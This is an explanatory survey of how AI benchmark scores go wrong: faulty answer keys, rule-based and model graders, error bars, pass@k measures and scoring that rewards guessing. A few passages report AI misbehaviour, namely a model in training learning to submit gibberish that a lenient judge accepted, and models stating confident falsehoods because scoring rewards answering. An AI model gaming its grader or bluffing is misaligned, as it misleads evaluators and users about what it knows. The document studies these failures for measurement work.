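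*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its reference solution, and several models tried each question eight times. A team of in-house experts then made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to the others that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts chose between the corrections or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The experts couldn't establish whether the remaining 689 were correct.

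The exam was better than these figures suggest, because some of the 1,143 had a fault only in the reference solution, which doesn't affect scores. Among the mathematics questions that didn't pass unchanged, more than 92% had a valid problem statement and about 60% had a valid answer, while 37% had a wrong one. Two thirds of the reference solutions were invalid, so many correct answers came with bad arguments.

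The exam's makers probably increased the share of wrong keys by accepting only questions that leading models of the time failed, because a model almost always "fails" a question with a wrong key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. As models improve on any benchmark, bad problems similarly make up a growing share of the unsolved ones.

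On the corrected exam, GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 40.4% to 48.2%. The seven models compared stayed in the same order, except that the corrections broke a tie. But Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to about 5, although under the formula a(1 − e), removing errors should widen a gap.

The questions whose statement or answer changed account for this. Before the corrections, Gemini scored 19% on them and GPT-5.2 scored 14%. Afterwards, Gemini scored 49% and GPT-5.2 scored 52%. Gemini had led before the corrections either because it matched more wrong keys or because it was better at working out what a flawed question meant.

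Corrected keys also made the models look less overconfident. Zhai and colleagues asked models how sure they were and computed a calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. A bad key causes some confident right answers to be counted as fluent errors, so the count will be too high.

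Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models they tested alongside others. One Qwen model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained 8.2 points, near the bottom of the range for all the models, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it.

### Matching a wrong key

If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the key may have been in its training data. The strength of this evidence depends on the answer. A model could hardly reproduce a key's typing error in the middle of a 25-digit number without having trained on it. If the key gave 32 regions instead of 31 for the six points on a circle, a match would prove little, because the author and the model could both have followed the doubling pattern. A model may also match the key on an ambiguous question simply by interpreting it as the author did.

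When a problem is faulty, an answer that differs from the key can also show that the model did the work. One of FrontierMath's public sample problems had a mistake in its statement, and Epoch AI found that several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written. A model reciting a memorised key would have given the author's number.

Wrong answers in the key could also provide a better test of whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath helped its models. A company's models may do better on the problems it has seen because those problems happen to be easier. That would not explain why a model reproduced the author's typing errors only on those problems.

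### Finding the bad keys

An auditor has to solve a suspect problem again without looking at the key, because people who know the key's answer tend to find reasons for it. Doing this by hand for every problem takes too long, so auditors now use models for the first pass. Several strong models, preferably from different developers, solve each problem a few times. The auditor starts with the problems where the models agree with each other but not with the key. A mathematician then settles each case by finding the step where either the reference solution or the models' solution goes wrong.

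EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test of how well agreement among models identifies wrong answer keys. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering academic subjects. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong on all 63. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of them.

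The method rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed many wrong keys. An earlier expert review had corrected the keys to 85 of the same questions, and the twelve models had unanimously disagreed with the old key on only 34 of them. An auditor who checked only unanimous disagreements would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

The problems that every model fails are therefore a sensible place to look next, even if the models give different answers. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of 612 medical questions by Claude Opus 5.5. Its flags held up for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed, but for only 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all the flagged questions raised every model's score by two or three points and barely changed the models' ranking.

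Statistics on which models get a question right can help too. For example, a question is suspicious if weak models answer it correctly more often than strong ones. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that uses such patterns to choose questions for experts to review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it chose were flawed.

Agreement between models is better evidence in mathematics than on multiple-choice tests. Two models that produce the same 25-digit number have either solved the problem or made exactly the same mistake, while wrong answers on a multiple-choice test can easily coincide. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong according to the key on multiple-choice questions about images, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled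 the answers between questions. Some of those shared answers were probably right, since the keys had errors too.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced that Epoch AI had begun auditing other AI benchmarks as well, under the name Benchmark Reviews.

### Keeping the models' mistakes out of the key

Models make some of the same mistakes, so an audit that starts from their agreement can write those mistakes into the key. Suppose the models agree on an answer that differs from the key on 40 of 1,000 problems, and the key is wrong on 25 of those. A reviewer who always accepts the models' answer changes all 40, which raises their scores by 4 percentage points instead of the 2.5 they would gain if only the wrong answers were corrected. The key then has 15 new errors, so later models gain marks for repeating the old mistakes, and a better model that avoids them loses marks.

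When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) treats this as a reason to review the key, not as evidence that it is wrong, because the models may share gaps in their knowledge or misread the question in the same way. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight AI answers to the same medical question often agreed on a wrong option. When all eight agreed, their answer differed from the published key 13% to 22% of the time on three benchmarks and 79% of the time on a much harder one. Some of those keys may be wrong, but it would be reckless to assume that bad keys explain most of the 79%.

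One safeguard is to have a reviewer defend the published key. In the medical audit, the auditor chose its own answer before judging the key, without seeing the tested models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then went over all 136 flags and rejected 11. Because the audit relied on models throughout, an error the models share could survive both stages. *From Small to Large* releases the flagged questions for clinicians to check.

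Confronting models with contrary evidence helps only a little. When *Unanimously Wrong* tested this, the models abandoned 14% to 26.5% of their wrong unanimous answers and 3% to 5.5% of their right ones.

Reviewers can check some disputed answers directly. Anyone who doubts that 360 has 24 divisors can list them, and a short program can often test a formula on small cases that can be counted. For a general claim, the reviewer should try to find the false step before reading the model's explanation of why the key is wrong, because that explanation may itself be a fluent error. A proof in Lean can also settle the dispute if the formal statement matches the intended problem. When none of this works, the reviewer can mark the problem as undecided, as Zhai and colleagues did with 689 questions.

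If GPT-5.5 did find many of FrontierMath's errors, the corrections could have favoured OpenAI's models. The results show little sign of that, since the rankings stayed similar and an Anthropic model came first. But they don't rule out a mistake that every company's models make.

Such a mistake is hardest to find when the answer key contains it too. For GSM8K-Platinum, a person read each problem that at least one model failed, but this method still misses a wrong key that every model matches. To find those keys, an auditor has to check some of the problems that every model gets "right". The medical audit checked 60 of them and flagged none, but with a sample that small, as many as 5% of such keys could be wrong without the audit finding one. The auditor was also a model, so a person would have to work through the same 60 questions to find any mistake it shared with the others.

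## Comparing a model's answer with the key

A grading program can give the wrong mark even when its key is correct. It has to find the final answer in a model's reply that may run to several pages, put that answer into a standard form and decide whether it equals the key.

### Finding the final answer

Testers usually tell the model to put its answer in a set place, such as a box (as in MATH) or a last line that begins with "Answer:". In FrontierMath, the model submits its answer as code, so the grader doesn't have to find it in the text.

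Models don't always follow the instruction. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) describes marking one set of replies with three different programs. The replies came from Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, which had tried 500 MATH problems eight times each. The prompt asked for an "Answer:" line, but Qwen's training had taught it to box its answers, and it often left the line out. A program that looked only for the line gave the model 18.55%. When the program also accepted boxed answers, the score rose to 78.15%. A third program, which compared answers by algebra instead of by matching text, gave 96.35%. (It also searched the replies in its own way, so algebra may not explain all of the last 18 points.)

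The choice of grading program can decide whether a model seems to have improved. After further training to shorten its replies, Qwen3-8B scored 66 points higher under the first program but 3 points lower under the third. The trained model wrote the "Answer:" line more often and sometimes left out the box. The third program could read a number from that line but not a word such as "north", so it missed some right answers.

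Grading programs can also misjudge an answer that has several parts. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example whose key is a list of ten whole numbers, −2 to 2 and 10 to 14. The model found all ten but put five in one box and five in another, and two of the three rule-based programs marked it wrong. If a program instead accepted a reply when any of its boxes matched the key, a model asked for the number of divisors of 360, which is 24, could box both 6 and 24 and be marked correct.

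### Comparing by text and by algebra

Once the program has the answer, it normalises the text by removing differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces, dollar signs and a final full stop. The simplest programs then check whether the answer and the key are the same string of characters.

Suppose the key is 1/√2 and two models answer √2/2 and 0.7071. Both strings differ from the key, so string matching rejects both, although √2/2 exactly equals 1/√2. The test-builder could add a rule for square roots in denominators, but would need another rule to match (x − 1)² with x² − 2x + 1, and more for other equivalent forms.

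A computer algebra system, such as SymPy, handles these cases more generally. It reads both answers as mathematical expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies. If the key is 1/√2, the program accepts √2/2 because the difference simplifies to 0. It rejects 0.7071, which differs from 1/√2 by about 0.000007. Rejecting 0.7071 is correct if the problem asks for an exact value, but not if it asks for four decimal places.

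Some programs allow a small numerical difference, so they accept 0.7071 for √2/2, but they can also accept wrong answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a program that accepts any answer within 0.01% of the key. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the key was 10,000 or more. AIME answers are at most 999, so the program would reject any wrong whole number. For the 25-digit answer to the FrontierMath sample problem, it would accept more than 10²⁰ wrong whole numbers.

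A computer algebra system can misgrade an answer even when no rounding is involved. It will usually simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1, although the first expression has no value at x = 1, so it may accept a wrong answer to a problem about where a function is defined. It may also reject √(x²) when the key is x, if it hasn't been given the problem's condition that x is positive. Better programming can't remove every such failure, because Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide, for all expressions built from a short list of ordinary functions, whether an expression is always zero.

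Often the program can't parse the model's answer. If the key is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) and the model writes "all real numbers except −4", a person sees at once that they are the same set, but the algebra system can't compare them because it needs a formula rather than an English phrase.

To measure how often four rule-based programs reject right answers, Xin rewrote about 5,000 answers without changing their meaning. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Hard mathematics caused few of the failures. When Math-Verify, a widely used library, ran with its default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of its failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection. With different settings, the same library gave the opposite verdict on half of the answer pairs.

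Real replies are easier to mark than Xin's rewrites. Math-Verify accepted only 80% of the rewrites with its default settings, but it also scored Qwen3-8B at 96.35%, so it can't have rejected more than 3.65% of Qwen's replies, right or wrong. Xin acknowledges that models don't produce all the variants equally often.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three rule-based grading programs on models' replies in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). When a program accepted an answer, the answer was right more than 99% of the time, but on average the programs rejected 14% of the right answers. The programs did worse with stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers. The study checked the programs against GPT-4o's marks, which closely matched those of two human markers on a sample of 1,000.

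### Using a model as the judge

A model judge can read an answer written in words, such as "all real numbers except −4". It receives the problem, the key and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply gives an answer equivalent to the key. Sometimes it needs the problem to make that decision. In another case from *Hybrid Reinforcement*, the key gives the condition ℧(a) = 0 for a number a, while the model wrote that the number has no prime factors above 10¹⁰⁰. The two answers match only because the problem defines ℧ as a count of such factors. A judge based on OpenAI's o3 accepted the model's answer.

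Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a long prompt as a judge to mark models' answers to IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers. The judge must state the key, extract the model's answer, compare the two and give a verdict, ignoring the reasoning in the solution. The prompt lists √2/2 and 1/√2 as equivalent, as well as 1/2 and 0.5, and the order of elements in a set doesn't matter. The judge must also "actively try to prove they are the same before concluding they are different", but give no credit for an incomplete answer.

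The judge was rarely too generous, despite that last instruction. Luong and colleagues compared its marks with human marks on 800 solutions. It accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers (0.4%) and rejected 8 of 525 right ones (1.5%). The solutions came from only two models, one of them Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, so the judge may do worse with replies in an unfamiliar style.

Other judges are much less accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of marking errors, mostly from work on training models. In one study, a rule-based program marking answers to MATH problems rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based programs mostly err by rejecting right answers and model judges by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions.

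Despite these errors, researchers increasingly use model judges, because symbolic programs fail on so many kinds of answer. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing symbolic comparison with a model judge and shows cases that two popular marking frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, get wrong. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that, on questions from many subjects, a rule-based program accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that a Gemini judge marked correct. Gemini may have wrongly accepted some of the rest, but lists and phrases caused the most disagreement, and rules handle those worst.

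A tester can combine the two methods by running the rules first and sending only the rejected answers to a judge. The rules quickly accept the easy cases, and the judge has fewer chances to accept a wrong answer. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the share of right answers accepted rose by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still right.

Judges sometimes pass replies that contain no answer, a mistake that rule-based programs largely avoid. Huang and colleagues gave judges empty or irrelevant text in place of an answer. One small mathematical model accepted one kind of this text 77.9% of the time. Larger models generally did better, but size alone didn't solve the problem. Models trained to give only a verdict, without writing out any reasoning, almost never accepted such text.

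A judge's mistakes matter most when developers use its marks to train a model, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. In one of Huang and colleagues' training runs, the model began submitting single symbols and gibberish, and its marks rose while its real accuracy fell. A model taking a benchmark isn't being trained on the judge's marks, although it may have learned to submit such answers in earlier training.

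### Omni-MATH-2 and its two judges

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems that came with a small judge model, Omni-Judge. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned the set and then tested the judge.

Ballon and colleagues first made sure that every problem statement displayed properly. A mathematician then read all the statements twice, looking for problems that lacked necessary information or that no judge could mark against a short key. The team edited 647 statements and set aside 247 problems, including 115 that asked for a proof, 61 that involved an image and 54 that asked for an estimate. The remaining 4,181 problems became the main test. The team did not check the answer keys systematically.

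Five models then solved these problems, and both Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini marked every answer.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Changing the judge moved Gemini from third place to first. The two judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and scored Kimi about 4 points higher.

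Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed, to find out which judge was wrong. In 14 cases the problem or its key was faulty. They could settle 84 of the others, and Omni-Judge was wrong on 81 of those (96.4%).

That figure applies only to disagreements between the judges, which occurred on 8% of GPT-5's answers. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge mismarked roughly 6 or 7% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake. The mathematicians didn't examine the other four models' answers.

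GPT-5's scores from the two judges differ by only one point, or about 44 answers, but the judges disagreed on 338 answers. Omni-Judge must have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Most of Omni-Judge's errors therefore cancelled out in the total, which makes it look far more accurate than it was.

Some of Omni-Judge's errors were elementary. In a problem about a cone, the key was 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6. Omni-Judge rejected the answer, although any computer algebra system would have found the two expressions equal.

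In a harder case, the key was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 had simplified this to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounds up to 7. Small cases like this suggest that the formulas agree, but confirming it for every n takes a short proof. GPT-5 mini accepted the answer, but Omni-Judge rejected it, partly because one formula involved rounding and the other did not.

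GPT-5 mini occasionally graded an answer wrongly because it followed a faulty key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it didn't match the key. Omni-Judge marked it correct, but only because GPT-5's solutions included the four listed pairs.

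Both judges often misgraded answers to the problems that Ballon and colleagues had set aside. On 28 of the problems with a missing image, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Both judges also rejected many good estimates. One contest's scoring formula gave 25 points for an exact count and would have given GPT-5's estimate 18.44, but Omni-Judge compared the estimate with the exact value and rejected it.

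### How marking errors change the score

Suppose the key is right and a model answers a fraction a of the problems correctly. The marker has a false rejection rate r, the share of right answers it rejects, and a false acceptance rate f, the share of wrong answers it accepts. The model gets marks for a(1 − r) of the problems by being right and for (1 − a)f by being wrong, so its measured score is

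a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

With a = 0.95, r = 0.03 and f = 0.05, the score is 0.9215 + 0.0025 = 0.924. The model loses 2.85 points to false rejections and gains only 0.25 from false acceptances, although the marker is more likely to misjudge a wrong answer than a right one. There are simply few wrong answers left to accept. The same marker flatters a weak model:

| True accuracy | Points lost to false rejection | Points gained from false acceptance | Measured score |
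| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4.0 | 23.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 62.5% |
| 95% | 2.85 | 0.25 | 92.4% |
| 100% | 3.0 | 0 | 97.0% |

A tester could mistake the 3% that a perfect model loses here for very hard problems.

The formula can also be written as f + (1 − f − r)a, a form that Gupta and Joshi use to analyse training. This form makes it easier to see that marking errors, like wrong keys, shrink the gap between two models, here to 92% of its true size. A tester who knows f and r can calculate the true accuracy as (0.924 − 0.05)/0.92 = 0.95.

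This correction assumes that the marker treats all models alike, and Omni-Judge did not. Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 95% but writes answers in unusual forms, so the marker rejects 8% of its right answers. Another has a true accuracy of 90% but writes more plainly, so the marker rejects only 1% of its right answers. With f = 0.05 for both, the first scores 87.7% and the second 89.6%. The weaker model scores higher, and applying one average correction to both scores won't change the order.

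### Checking the marker

The most direct check is to have a person mark some of the replies, which needn't take long when the answers are short. *Automated evaluation of LLMs for math benchmark*, an account of a small benchmark project, gives a time of about an hour and a half per model for 105 questions.

For a strong model, it is best to check the rejected replies first. In the example with a true accuracy of 95%, the marker rejects 76 of every 1,000 replies, and about 28 of those are right. A person who reads all 76 will find nearly all of the marking errors, while a random 100 replies would contain about three. It is realistic for about 37% of rejected replies to be right. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected replies were correct.

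The person should also read a random sample of the accepted replies, ideally without seeing the program's marks. Even if they find no errors in 100 of them, about 3% of all accepted replies could still be wrong. The report should give separate figures for false acceptances and false rejections, because the two can cancel out, as they did for GPT-5 under Omni-Judge.

Testers can also test a grader on made-up answers before using it. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes testing a model grader on 273 cases, including exact answers, wrong answers, numbers off by one and blank replies. The grader made three errors, all on blank replies. The fix was to have an ordinary program mark blank replies wrong.

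The value of such a test depends on its cases. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), a program accepted 247 of 248 correct answers, but 201 of the 248 were exact copies of the key. Only the other 47 tested whether the program could recognise a different form. It rejected one of these, which differed from the key only in how the fraction 25/2 was written.

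Testers who publish a score should also publish the judge's name and version, its full prompt, the rule for finding the answer and any numerical tolerance. Luong and colleagues printed their whole prompt, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) appears to reuse it for checking final answers. If testers publish the models' replies as well, anyone can mark them again with a better judge. Anyone who does this should re-mark every model in the comparison, because changing the judge alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 6.5 points but did not raise Kimi K2 Thinking's.

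## Turning marks into a score: error bars, guesses and refusals

Once the marker has passed or failed every answer, the tester usually reports the share that passed. A score of 80% on a 30-problem contest means 24 right answers. It doesn't show how much luck went into those 24, how many attempts the model had at each problem, or whether the model admitted it was stuck on the other six or wrote fluent wrong answers.

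### Error bars

The 30 problems in a contest are only a sample of the kind of problem testers want to measure a model on, so another 30 of the same difficulty would give a somewhat different score. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score and the model's true accuracy on such problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for right-or-wrong marks as √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the share of right answers and n is the number of problems.

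A score of 80% on 30 problems has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.073, or about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many problems. A margin of 2 points each way would take about 1,500 problems.

The standard error formula stops working near 100% accuracy. A model that solves all 30 problems gets a standard error of zero, but a model with a true accuracy of 90% would also solve all 30 about 4% of the time.

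A model's answers vary from run to run, so testers often give it several attempts at each problem. Balunovic and colleagues use four, and they compute their margins as if all the answers were independent. For a 30-problem contest that means 120 answers, which cuts the 14-point margin to 7. Miller warns against pooling answers this way. If a model always solves the same 24 problems and always fails the other six, running it again gives no new information about how it would do on different problems.

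Repeated runs show how stable the score is on the same problems. Balunovic and colleagues collected 100 solutions to each problem in one contest, split them into 25 scores based on four attempts per problem, and found that the scores were close together. This supports using four attempts, but the next contest could still give a different result. Miller calculates that if a model's chances of solving the problems are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, four attempts per problem cut the standard error by about 29% compared with one attempt, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than 42%.

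Comparing two models problem by problem is better than comparing their totals. Suppose one model solves 24 of 30 problems and another solves 21. Treating the scores as separate measurements gives a gap of 10 percentage points with a margin of error of 22. But if the better model solved all of the other's 21 problems and three more, the margin falls to about 11, because the models differed on only three problems. The gap could still be due to chance. When Balunovic and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2025, GPT-5 had the highest average score, but its rank could have been anywhere from first to fourth.

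### Three scores from the same answers

Testers can also turn several attempts at each problem into a score in different ways. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of four problems:

| Problem | Key | The model's answers | Number right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divisors of 360 | 24 | 24, 24, 24, 24, 24 | 5 |
| Subsets of {1, ..., 12} with no two consecutive numbers | 377 | 377, 376, 377, 233, 377 | 3 |
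| Regions made by joining six points on a circle | 31 | 32, 32, 31, 32, 32 | 1 |
| FrontierMath's polynomial at x = 19 | a 25-digit number | five different wrong numbers | 0 |

*Single-attempt accuracy* is the share of all attempts that are right, here 9 of 20, or 45%. A *majority vote* takes the most common answer to each problem. That answer is right for the first two problems, which gives 50%. *Best of five* counts a problem as solved if any of the five attempts is right, which gives 75%. Papers often write these measures as pass@1, maj@5 and pass@5.

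Best of five shows whether a model can get a question right in five tries, but picking out the right answer takes an answer key. A user who asked about the circle five times would see 32 four times and 31 once, with no reason to pick 31. The measure also rewards varied guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guessed at random would score about 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%.

Users can also take a majority vote over a model's answers, because voting doesn't require an answer key. It helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. When most of the model's answers follow the same wrong pattern, as with the circle, voting discards the right answer.

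A model can also choose among its own attempts without the key. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Balunovic and colleagues had each model write 32 proofs for every problem, then judge them in a knockout tournament to pick a winner. GPT-5 came first with 38% of the points. One of the human graders looked at some of the proofs before selection and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without it. Papers use "best of n" for this method as well as for selection with the key, so a reader has to check which one produced a score.

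### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's answer has a chance p of being right, answering scores p on average and abstaining scores 0. Answering therefore never lowers the expected score, even when p is one in a thousand.

Suppose two models can each solve the same 70 of 100 problems, and their guesses on the other 30 have a 10% chance of being right. If one model abstains on those 30, it scores 70. If the other guesses, it scores about 73 and gives about 27 wrong answers, which may be as fluent as its right ones. The benchmark ranks the guesser higher, though most people would rather work with the model that abstains.

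A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. That is more than 0, the score for abstaining, when p(1 + k) > k, so a model should answer only if

p > k/(1 + k).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Giving credit for a blank also sets a threshold. The AMC, the multiple-choice contest that leads to the AIME, gives 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer, so a student should answer when more than 25% sure. A random pick from the five options is right 20% of the time, so it scores less on average than a blank.

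*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong scoring is one reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. Three of the paper's four authors were at OpenAI. A model's first stage of training, on a huge body of text, leaves gaps in its knowledge, which it fills with plausible inventions. For example, someone's birthday may appear only once in the text, and the model can't work it out from a pattern. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but developers choose their data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, which favour models that guess.

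Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including MATH, Omni-MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that adding tests for made-up answers will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the questions of existing benchmarks, so that a model can answer only when it is likely enough to be right.

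*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, tested the idea on four leading models using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. But the reported scores imply that it also cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5's score rose from 5% to 28%.

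When the questions stated the penalty for wrong answers, using two answers improved every model's score at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers and didn't abstain. The models were still badly overconfident. Without this two-answer check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so never answering would have scored higher.

### Objections to the incentive argument

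*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model does not choose to guess. According to the paper, a model only ever computes the next piece of text, so it has no separate option to withhold an answer, and rewards change the style of its output but not the need to produce some. But "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more or less likely. Current models differ widely in how often they abstain, which is hard to explain if incentives affect only style.

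Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises scores, but not how much of models' guessing comes from this incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they name both lack of knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but don't separate the two experimentally. If lack of knowledge is the main cause, changing the scoring will help less than they hope.

Stating a penalty also helps only if the model can act on it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier training method for this purpose whose developers reported that their models did not learn to behave differently for different confidence targets. Mathematics adds another difficulty because a model may be unsure of one step in a long solution. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that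 replacing a single claim with "I don't know" often makes the response incoherent, since the steps depend on each other.

Penalties also magnify errors in the answer key. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong and a wrong answer loses 9 points, a perfect solver who answers everything averages 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0 points per question, the same as a model that never answers. Heavy penalties therefore require a very accurate key. First Proof, in which experts mark whole proofs, also uses negative marks.

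Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a model a question. A model that is careful only when told that mistakes lose points could therefore score well on a benchmark that states its penalties.

### Measuring guesses on factual questions

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The test doesn't cover mathematics, where a model can sometimes check a calculation by doing it another way instead of relying on recall, as it must for a date.

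The current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. In early December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 4%.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, at 8%. A model with a high rate can also give few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, where the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is that 12% divided by the 21% it fails to get right, or roughly 57%. A model that answered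 40% of the questions correctly and 15% incorrectly would have a rate of only 25%, although it would give more wrong answers than Fable.

This matters when the rate feeds into a ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index, and gives a weight of 5% to the share of missed questions on which the model didn't give a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 therefore gets about 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.1 for abstaining. If it correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, to 12/20 or 60%, and its total would fall slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because another right answer always raises it.

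Models have improved since the test began. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that, at launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%, so GPT-5 gave more wrong answers than right ones and Grok 4 gave about as many of each. Only three leading models had a net score above zero.

### Unsolvable problems and false theorems

On some tests, the right response is to object to the question. A tester can make a problem unsolvable by removing a fact the solver needs. If Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and "some more" in May, nobody can work out the total. The answer key must then accept a reply that explains what is missing. The keys for Omni-MATH-2's missing-image problems did not, and two model judges marked nearly every such reply wrong.

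Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, criticise most earlier tests of this kind for altering easy problems that models may have seen in training, and for producing ambiguous or contradictory questions. A model that assumes a value for a missing number may be giving a helpful answer, so it is hard to say whether that counts as an error.

They therefore gave models false theorems to prove. Any claimed proof of a false theorem must contain an error, so the marker can reject it without finding the error. They started with more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions. GPT-5 mini used each problem's solution to write a false but plausible version, and a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad improved the wording and threw out poor versions. Of the 501 problems left, 318 were originally proof problems and 183 had asked for a final answer.

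In one problem, the corners of a hexagon are the four corners of a 10 × 10 square and two given points inside it. The original task was to find the difference between the hexagon's largest and smallest possible areas, which is 44. The altered task is to show that the difference is 40.

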